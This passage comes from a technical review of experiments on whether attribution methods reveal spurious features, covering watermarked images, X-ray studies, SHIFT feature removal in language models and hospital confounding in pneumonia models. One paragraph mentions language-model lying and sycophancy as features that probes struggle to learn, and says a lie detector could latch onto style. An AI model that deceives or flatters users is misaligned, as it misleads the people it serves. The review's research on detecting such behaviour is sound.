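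Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute the ground truth behind both masks. They found that a model trained on this dataset can reach high accuracy on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. The model could therefore be using either, so a map that highlights the dog isn't necessarily wrong. Cutting out the animal doesn't show which one the model uses, because the hole still has the animal's shape.

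Their solution is to make the original image less informative about the label. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then plant the feature according to the new label. A model that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is chance level at r = 0.5. With 200 test images, the probability of reaching 95% accuracy by guessing is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a model that reaches it must be using the planted feature.

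Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs each of eight bird species and paired species that a network easily confuses. They planted one of five features in the images of one class:

- a blur around the edge of the picture
- a darker centre
- a stripe with shifted colours
- a stripe of random pixels
- a watermark made of "IMG" and four digits

They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with r = 0.5 and examined the maps of the 70% that reached a test accuracy above 95%. They measured the share of the total absolute attribution that fell inside the region where the feature can appear. They expected this share to be close to 100%, since nothing outside the region predicts the label.

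None of the five methods reached this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. A pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it, on average, but nearly a third of the attribution went to pixels with no information about the label. LIME, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image) and GradCAM (which maps where the network's last filters respond) did worse.

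Some of that remaining third may be accurate. High accuracy limits how often the other pixels change the model's decision, but not how much they change its confidence. This is also why c received a third of the total SHAP in the worked example. A large network trained on 2,000 images with random labels can also memorise individual birds. Measuring how the output changes when only the background pixels change would show how much of the attribution outside the region is wrong.

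The methods often detected a watermark more readily than its absence. The absence is just as informative here, because a network can use it to predict the negative class. Averaging over the two classes would give an intermediate score that is accurate for neither.

Three further experiments varied the conditions:

- **Training progress.** As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must rely more on the planted feature. SHAP showed this clearly for watermarks, but for other combinations of method and feature the trend was slight or noisy.
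- **Visibility.** Zhou and colleagues made each feature more or less visible without changing the region it occupied. Only SHAP on watermarks improved consistently with visibility, so the one clear pattern favoured artefacts that a person could have seen anyway.
- **Competing information.** They raised r from 0.5 to 1 in 120 runs, which gradually restored the link between the birds and the labels.

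For the last experiment, they derived a range from the Shapley value, with classification accuracy as the gain. Consider a perfect classifier. The planted feature alone gives an accuracy of 1, the original image alone gives at most r, and neither gives 0.5. The planted feature's share of the gain above 0.5 is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-a)\big]}{1-0.5}=1.5-a\;\ge\;1.5-r$$

where a is the accuracy from the original image alone. At r = 0.75, the planted feature should receive at least 75%. SHAP on watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but did not do so for the other features. This is weaker evidence against the methods than the first experiment, because the range applies to accuracy and the maps describe the model's output, and the two can differ without either being wrong.

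### Known and unknown spurious signals

A researcher who plants a watermark knows where to look for it, but an auditor usually doesn't, and might never see an attribution map of an image that contains the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around this difference. They used hand X-rays to predict the stage of bone development, knee X-rays to grade arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of a single class.

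Before testing any explanation, they checked directly, without using attributions, whether the model relied on the signal. They took images that the model did not assign to the target class, added the signal and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. If it switched more than 85% of the time, they called the model "spurious". If it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class, they called it "normal".

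They then compared maps from the two models:

- The **known-signal detection measure** compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with a mask that highlights only the signal. A high value means that the method finds a signal the user already suspects.
- The **cause-for-concern measure** compares the two models' maps of an image without the signal. A high value means that nothing in the map would alert a user who has only ordinary images.
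- The **false-alarm measure** compares the two models' maps of an image that contains the signal. A high value means that a user might blame a normal model. A variant compares the normal model's map with the mask.

The table gives the results for the hospital tag, all as SSIM scores. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

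| Images | Method | Known signal | Normal model against mask | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Hands | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Knees | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
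| Knees | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The first two columns of scores are the most informative pair for the two-environment question because they use the same mask and differ only in the model. The gap between them measures how much the method responds to what the model learned, and it is small. For integrated gradients, the gap is 0.21 on hands, 0.06 on knees and 0.02 on dogs. For plain gradients on dogs, it is −0.05, so the maps of a model that ignored the tag matched the tag slightly better than those of a model that relied on it.

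Guided backpropagation scores best for known signals on all three datasets, but it also has the highest false-alarm scores. Adebayo and colleagues had found a likely reason in their 2020 study. When they replaced a large network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, the method's maps hardly changed. A method that barely depends on the later layers can still outline a tag, but it can't show whether the model uses the tag.

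The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For the three methods other than guided backpropagation, they lie between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the study's scale, so the two models' maps differed on ordinary images. But two normal models trained with different random seeds might differ as much, and a difference doesn't show what is wrong. An auditor with only one model also has no second map to compare. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown signal. That seems right for an auditor, although the scores alone don't establish it.

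The blurred background was difficult even for users who knew about it. None of the methods reliably showed that a model relied on it.

The study also tested two kinds of explanation that don't score pixels. The first, TCAV, uses example images of a concept supplied by the user. It finds the direction in a hidden layer that separates them from other images, and measures how the class score changes along it. When the user tested for the spurious signal itself, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. With only clinical concepts, such as particular joints of the hand, the results for the spurious and normal models looked alike. The second kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. The top images contained the signal only if the test image did too.

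### What people concluded from the maps

Both projects asked people to judge models. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Maps shown | Median, normal model | Median, spurious background | Median, mislabelled training data |
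|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Two of the three methods lowered the rating of the spurious model by two points. Most participants said that its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the model trained on mislabelled data more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong. Wrong labels are easy to spot for familiar dog breeds, so Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might use the maps more in tasks they know less about.

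The 2022 study recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. It warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants in a control condition saw only predictions.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
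| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Without a warning, all three explanations lowered its median from 4 to 3, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. The explanations therefore made people less confident in the model but didn't lead them to reject it. These ratings call for some caution, because participants who were warned but saw only predictions rated the spurious model higher than the normal one.

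These results limit the finding about snow and wolves rather than contradict it. People can recognise snow as irrelevant once they see it. The 2022 participants who knew nothing in advance had to both notice a signal and judge it irrelevant, and their ratings suggest that maps helped them only slightly.

### Watermarks in three training settings

The experiment closest to the two-environment test is *Feature salience*, in which Clark and colleagues retested the 2019 watermark result. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 pixels square, and a pale translucent logo with text. They prepared three versions of the dataset:

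- **Confounded:** 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures have the watermark.
- **Balanced:** half of the pictures of each animal have it.
- **No watermark:** none of the pictures have it.

The first setting corresponds to environment A and the second to a decorrelated environment. Models trained in the third setting have never seen the feature, so this setting separates two things that a decorrelated environment does not. Clark and colleagues trained small convolutional networks in each setting, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points per split. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), here the probability that a model rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

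| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Test data without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

In the first row, performance falls by 0.13 when the correlation disappears, which shows that these models rely on the watermark. The models trained on balanced data perform equally well in every environment. An attribution that reflects reliance should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the first-row models than in those trained on balanced data.

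To test this, Clark and colleagues took the same test images with and without the watermark and computed maps with five methods. Their metric, the relative importance of the watermarked area, is

$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\text{mean absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{mean absolute attribution of all pixels}}$$

The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12%. An RIW of 1 means these pixels matter as much as the average pixel, and an RIW of 2 means they receive about 24% of the total attribution. The maximum RIW is 8.3. Two comparison rows, an edge-detection filter and the brightness of the image, use no model. The values below are averages over cat and dog pictures with the watermark.

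| Method | Model trained on confounded data | Balanced data | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |
| Edge filter | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Image brightness | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

On pictures without the watermark, every value lies between about 1.0 and 1.2. These results reproduce, with the same LRP settings, the 2019 finding that the map of a model that relies on the watermark highlights it. But the map of a model that learned the watermark was uninformative also highlights it, as does an edge filter. Removing the correlation lowers the excess over 1 by only 20% to 32%, depending on the method. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

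Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explains. Across all three settings, the presence of the watermark in the test image explains 45% to 67%. The training setting explains 8% to 31%, mostly because the watermark scores highest in models trained without it. In a comparison of only the confounded and balanced settings, it explains 2% to 3%.

That last figure makes the methods look slightly worse than they are, because it pools watermarked and clean images and counts the large difference between the two as unexplained variation. On watermarked images alone, the published means and standard errors imply that the training setting explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation. The same calculation on all images reproduces the published 2% to 3%. The attributions do depend on what the model learned, most clearly for LRP-αβ, but the effect is far too small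 for someone looking at one map to tell which kind of model produced it.

Averaging over each environment's own images turns these values into a global score. For integrated gradients, the published means give:

| Test | Model trained on | Data | Average RIW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Confounded | Confounded | 1.46 |
| Fixed model | Confounded | Balanced | 1.48 |
| Fixed model | Confounded | No watermark | 1.11 |
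| Retrained model | Balanced | Balanced | 1.36 |

The score in the second row is correct as a measure of how much a fixed model relies on the watermark, because the watermark is as common as before. In the third row, the score drops because the watermark is gone from the images, although its absence still pushes the model towards "cat". Zhou and colleagues observed the same failure to capture the effect of an absent feature. The score is wrong in the last row, where it hardly changes even though the retrained model no longer gains or loses from the watermark. Averaging over thousands of images would give a very precise estimate of the same wrong value.

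### Whether salience is the whole explanation

Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution mostly reflects salience (brightness and sharp edges in the test image) and hardly depends on the model. Three details weaken their case.

The watermark affects even the models trained without it. Their AUROC falls from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones, so an attribution method isn't wrong to treat the watermark as something they rely on. The balanced models are a better test, but they too may use the watermark as a suppressor, processing its pixels to cancel its effect and detect the animal underneath. RIW sums absolute values over pixels, so it still counts positive and negative contributions that cancel in the output. Measuring how much each model's output changes when the watermark is added would show whether the output depends on it, and the paired images would make this easy.

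The choice of reference image also affects the attributions. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient along its path by the pixel's distance from the reference value, which is 0 (black) for every pixel here. A pale watermark increases that distance and so increases the attribution even if the gradient stays the same. If every pixel had the same gradient, RIW would be 1.40, the value in the table's brightness row.

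Clark and colleagues tested this dependence by reversing the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the models performed as before. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less importance than the same area in a clean picture. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced models. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, which suggests that they respond to edges.

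A ranking that reverses when the colour code does can't reliably show what a model uses. But the result is as much evidence against using a black reference as against attribution in general. The SHAP formula in the worked example measures distance from the feature's mean, so it would treat a dark pixel and a bright one alike if they were equally far from that mean.

The second experiment changed the brightness of the whole picture. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the third version, they left the brightness unchanged.

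The confounded models depended heavily on lightness. Their AUROC was 0.97 on confounded data, 0.87 on unchanged data and 0.64 on balanced data, where a quarter of the pictures are bright animals or dark vehicles. In the confounded data, every darkened picture is an animal and every brightened one is a vehicle, so both changes are equally informative. A sound method should give the lightness channel more importance for both darkened and brightened pictures.

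Only deconvolution did so, and only for the confounded models, which is the right pattern. The other four methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the models had learned. This gap between bright and dark pictures was wider for the confounded models, especially with LRP-αβ, so training had some effect on these methods' results too. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule out the influence of informativeness or novelty.

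The study used one simple network design and each method's default settings, so its results apply to the methods as people commonly run them on ordinary photographs. It doesn't show how the methods behave on much larger vision models or with a reference image chosen to suit the data.

### Are planted features too artificial?

A logo pasted onto a photograph has sharp edges, a fixed shape and a known location. Many of the signals that cause problems in practice are different. For example, a difference between two scanners may change every pixel slightly, so no mask could mark where it is. The results for watermarks might therefore be weak evidence about such a signal.

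Zhou and colleagues reply that nobody can check an attribution against a natural artefact that nobody has identified. Even when an artefact is known, it is hard to tell whether a particular model uses it or relies on sound features instead. Planting a feature and reassigning the labels solves both problems. Before any audit, they recommend training a model that has to use a known feature, running the planned attribution method on it, and checking that the feature appears in the results.

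The objection also weakens passes more than failures. A method that misses an obvious watermark is unlikely to find a faint one, so failures on planted features are informative. A pass is weaker evidence because the method could have highlighted the feature just because it stands out. Clark and colleagues extend this worry to natural images, where brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the tissue around them. A map may correctly highlight a lesion and still give no information about the model. They call for test features that blend into the image. The blur and lightness changes blend in better than a watermark, and the methods did no better on them.

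Some failures don't depend on visual salience. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Their networks reached over 97% accuracy, which only the articles could explain. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention weight over 11 training runs. Attention weights are a doubtful form of attribution, though, because the network had mixed information from neighbouring words before computing them.

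*AttributionLab* (2023) builds networks by hand instead of training them, so the features they rely on are known from the design. This removes the doubt about whether a network has memorised the birds or cancelled out the watermarks. But these networks may be unlike trained ones, so passing such a test is a minimum requirement for an attribution method.

In these experiments, attribution helped least with artefacts that nobody suspected. Those are the artefacts for which it would be most valuable, because researchers can check for a suspected one by querying the model directly.

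## Experiments on internal features of language models

The features in the experiments so far were columns of a table or regions of an image. Researchers have run similar tests on the internal features of language models, and some go a step further by removing the features that a score ranks high. Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of many learned directions, only a few of which are active for any given input:

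$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active, $b$ is a constant and $ε(x)$ is the part the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Each direction takes the place of an input column, but it has no name, so someone has to work out what it represents.

### SHIFT

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, making it an extreme environment A in which gender and profession both predict the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender and profession were uncorrelated.

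Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate how much setting each autoencoder feature to 0 would change the classifier's loss on the training biographies, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67 of them.
2. Read the texts that activate each feature most and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it bears on the task. The researchers judged that 55 did not, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
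3. Set those features to 0 whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies.

The score in step 1 is loss-based. For a biography x with label y, the effect of feature i on the classifier C is

$$-\log C(y\mid x,\ f_i=0)+\log C(y\mid x)$$

The researchers estimated this effect using integrated gradients with a reference value of 0, then averaged it over biographies. Zero is a more natural choice here than black was for pixels, since a sparse feature is inactive on most inputs.

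The score can't separate gender features from profession features, because both help to predict the label in the training data. Step 2 separates them, and results on the balanced data show whether it worked. All figures below are percentages on the balanced data. "Gender" is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, which should be 50% if the classifier doesn't use gender. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

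| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Follows profession in conflict cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 91.1 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 52.3 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 84.2 |
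| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 93.6 |

The last column follows from the first two. Gender and profession imply the same answer for half of the balanced biographies and opposite answers for the other half, the conflict cases (male nurses and female professors). If P and G are the accuracies for profession and gender, the classifier's output matches profession in a fraction ½ + P − G of the conflict cases and is correct in a fraction P + G − ½ of the rest. The original classifier's output matched gender in about three quarters of the conflict cases. After SHIFT, it matched profession in 84.5% of them, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 92.5% on the biographies where gender and profession agree.

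The other rows are baselines. Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier whose only inputs are an activation's similarities to a list of concept vectors. The two "skylines" replace human judgement with gender labels from the balanced data. One removes the 55 features that contribute most to predicting gender, and the other removes the 55 neurons that do. The researchers also tried applying SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. People who read the features did as well on average as the feature skyline, and 13 points better on the worst group.

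A ranking computed on the biased data could not have provided this evidence. Removing the 55 features would have changed little if they had only been correlated with whatever drove the output, and it would have lowered accuracy on both kinds of biography if they had carried gender and profession together.

### Larger models

That second failure seems to have happened, at least partly, on larger models. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran SHIFT on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. (They also list Pythia-70M, but their SHIFT accuracies for it are identical to those of 2024.) They compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, which ranks features by the size of their coefficients in a sparse linear model that predicts the label. People then pick out the gender features, as in SHIFT.

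| Method | 2B: profession | 2B: gender | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: gender | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6 | 79.5 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 51.6 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 52.4 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 | 52.8 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1 | 50.2 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 50.0 | 91.5 |
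| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 | 50.2 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 |

Without retraining, SHIFT brings the gender figure close to 50% but barely improves profession accuracy. On the 2B model, the formulas above put accuracy where gender and profession agree at 99.1% before removal and 74.4% after it, so the removal also damaged the classifier's use of profession. This calculation assumes that the gender figure describes the classifier's output, as it did in 2024, but Yin and colleagues describe it as how predictable gender is from the classifier's representation. A gender figure of 50% is weak evidence of a clean removal because random guessing would also produce it.

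Retraining repairs most of the damage, but the result applies to a new classifier, as in any test that retrains the model. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the retraining data, so the high worst-group accuracy suggests that little easily usable gender information was left.

SHIFT's advantage also shrank as model size increased. With retraining, it beat concept bottleneck probing by 9.8 points of profession accuracy on Pythia-70M, 4.1 on the 2B model and 1.3 on the 9B model.

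CircuitLasso performed about as well as SHIFT, although it estimates no causal effects. It ran seven to eight times faster, excluding the time people spent reading features. The choice of score apparently mattered little in this task, where both scores only had to put the gender features on a shortlist that a person then sorted.

### An automatic version of the test

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included it in their benchmark as "spurious correlation removal". It starts with a classifier trained on perfectly biased data, such as male professors and female nurses. A second probe, trained to predict gender, replaces the human judge. The procedure ranks the autoencoder's features by the absolute size of their contribution to this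 gender probe, sets the top n to 0 and measures the first classifier's profession accuracy on balanced data. The score is

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before removal, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 1 means that removal closes the whole gap, and a negative score means that it makes the classifier worse. Applied to the SHIFT results above without retraining, the formula gives 0.86 for Pythia-70M and 0.13 for the 2B Gemma model.

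The benchmark uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the spurious concept, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with review sentiment as the spurious concept. Karvonen and colleagues tested values of n from 5 to 500 and based their main results on 20. Among more than 200 autoencoders, the Matryoshka design, which learns features at several levels of generality, scored best on Gemma-2-2B. It had no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to that model's weaker representations of concepts such as professions. Other researchers have since used the metric to compare methods, as in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

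Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using it. Chanin, who is also one of the benchmark's authors, checked it in three ways:

- **Repeated runs.** He scored the same autoencoder with five random seeds. With ten features removed, the average was 0.174 and the standard deviation 0.008, so two autoencoders tested once each must differ by about 0.03 before the difference means anything.
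- **Training.** With 500 features removed, scores fell as autoencoders trained for longer. With ten removed, they fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison.
- **Known answers.** He trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, and added a perfect one that used the true directions. With ten features removed, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the trained ones.

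In the artificial data, the rank correlation between the score and how closely an autoencoder matched the true directions was +0.65 with ten features removed, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. Karvonen and colleagues had already noticed that rankings become inconsistent at 500, which is outside the range they recommend. But the correlation was already −0.31 at 50, and changing the artificial data gave correlations from +0.90 to −0.10 with ten features removed.

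One plausible reason is that the number of removed features is fixed. If a perfect autoencoder represents the spurious concept with a single feature, removing ten features also deletes nine others, whereas an autoencoder that spreads the concept over ten features loses nothing else. This would make the score a poor way to rank autoencoders, but it doesn't cast doubt on the measured changes in accuracy for SHIFT, where people chose which features to remove.

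*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how the metric's spurious concept depends on which concept the biased classifier learned. If the classifier is less accurate for profession than for gender, the procedure removes gender features. Otherwise, it removes profession features and measures gender accuracy.

### Which of two perfectly correlated features a classifier learns

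When two concepts both have a correlation of 1 with the label, no association score computed from the training labels can predict which one a classifier will use. A separate set of experiments measured this choice for 37 binary properties of text, including language, tone, the presence of code and whether the passage contains a lie. For each of 663 pairs of properties, the researchers trained a classifier on passages where the two coincide, such as Spanish code versus English prose, then tested it on passages where they imply opposite answers, such as Spanish prose and English code.

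Let D(A, B) be the average log-odds that the classifier gives, over both kinds of conflict passage, to the answer that A implies. D is positive if the classifier learned A and negative if it learned B. The researchers found that one number per feature, its strength s, accounts for most of the results:

$$D(A,B)\approx s_A-s_B$$

They fitted the strengths by least squares with one pair left out at a time, then predicted the winner of that pair. For Qwen3-1.7B, this gave the right winner for 92.4% of pairs when they fine-tuned the whole model and for 96.5% when they trained only a probe on its activations. Passage length predicted 53% of winners, and the words in the passages predicted about 67%.

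For probes, a short calculation explains why one number is enough. Suppose that switching feature A from one value to the other moves the average activation by a vector $\delta_A$, and that B moves it by $\delta_B$. The two features change together in training, so a simple probe points along $\delta_A+\delta_B$. A conflict passage lies at $\tfrac12(\delta_A-\delta_B)$ from the midpoint, and the probe's output there is

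$$(\delta_A+\delta_B)\cdot\tfrac12(\delta_A-\delta_B)=\tfrac12\big(\lVert\delta_A\rVert^2-\lVert\delta_B\rVert^2\big)$$

The probe therefore follows the feature that moves the activations further, and any overlap between the two directions cancels out. Real probes behave this way only approximately.

Fine-tuned models are less predictable. Their ranking of the 37 features correlates at 0.63 with the ranking for probes, so a result like SHIFT's, which concerns a linear classifier on activations, may not carry over to a fine-tuned model. The direction of the correlation between features also sometimes affects which one a model learns. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, while one trained to distinguish confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning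 runs gave nearly every passage the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest features in this model, so a lie detector trained on data where lies coincide with some stylistic habit would probably learn the habit instead. Adding one of the two kinds of conflict passage to the training data, with the intended label, usually helped. The classifier then handled the other kind correctly for 69% of pairs, but it failed systematically when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 (odds of roughly 330,000 to 1).

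These results need some caution because language models wrote most of the passages and checked their labels, and an AI system ran much of the experimental work. The researchers estimated about an 80% chance that the overall story is right, and thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

Strength is calculated from the classifier's behaviour on conflict passages, so it is not an attribution, but it could be used to check one. If a classifier follows language, a score meant to measure reliance should rank language above code, even when the score is computed only on passages where the two agree.

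### Where labels and human judgement come in

These procedures differ in what they need to know about the spurious concept before the final test.

| Procedure | Who or what selects the features to remove | Labels for the spurious concept |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, CircuitLasso | a person, from a ranked shortlist | none |
| Feature skyline | effect on gender accuracy, top 55 | yes, on balanced data |
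| Spurious correlation removal | contribution to a gender probe, top n | yes, to train the probe |

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with more specialised autoencoders and with labels instead of human judgement. It ranked features by their effect on gender accuracy in balanced data, and chose how many to remove using profession accuracy on a development set. Profession accuracy was 90.2% and worst-group accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for the original SHIFT. The improvement may come partly from the autoencoders and partly from the labels.

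Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove signals that nobody has identified in advance. Their experiment tests this only partly, because they had planted the gender correlation and knew about it when they judged the 67 features. The image study with unknown artefacts found that people do much worse without such a hint. A blind version would give the features to judges who know only that the task is to recognise professions. Judges also can't inspect what the autoencoder misses, which was 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

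SHIFT is meant for tasks without balanced data, such as those where the examples of each class come from different sources. But without any conflict cases, nobody can check whether the removal worked, and the Gemma results show that it can go wrong. A small sample would often be enough for this check. About 20 biographies of male nurses and female professors would distinguish a classifier that follows profession in 25% of conflict cases from one that does so in 85%.

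## Evidence from hospitals and other naturally differing sources

Hospitals differ in their scanners, staff and patients, and a network can learn those differences if they correlate with the diagnosis. Hospital data can therefore contain spurious features that nobody planted. Later work followed the approach of two chest X-ray studies.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but only 0.815 in Indiana.

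A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set. The network's AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH, so its result in Indiana was no worse than its results at either training hospital. Its AUROC of 0.931 on the combined set was high because telling the two hospitals apart also raised the score.

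A separate network trained to identify the source hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Zech and colleagues mapped which parts of 100 NIH images identified the source. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, partly because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side.

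These maps explain the network that identifies hospitals, so they show that information about the hospital was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, the researchers built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall but different rates at each hospital.

A model whose only input was the hospital would have an AUROC of ½ + ½(p − n), where p is the share of pneumonia patients who come from the hospital with the higher pneumonia rate, and n is the share of other patients who come from that hospital. The table compares this value with the trained networks' results.

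| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone (calculated) | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on patients from the two hospitals, but they did no better on patients from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The evidence that they also became worse in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence intervals there overlapped (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and 0.552 to 0.730 for the most unbalanced one).

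### COVID-19 models that used markers and positioning

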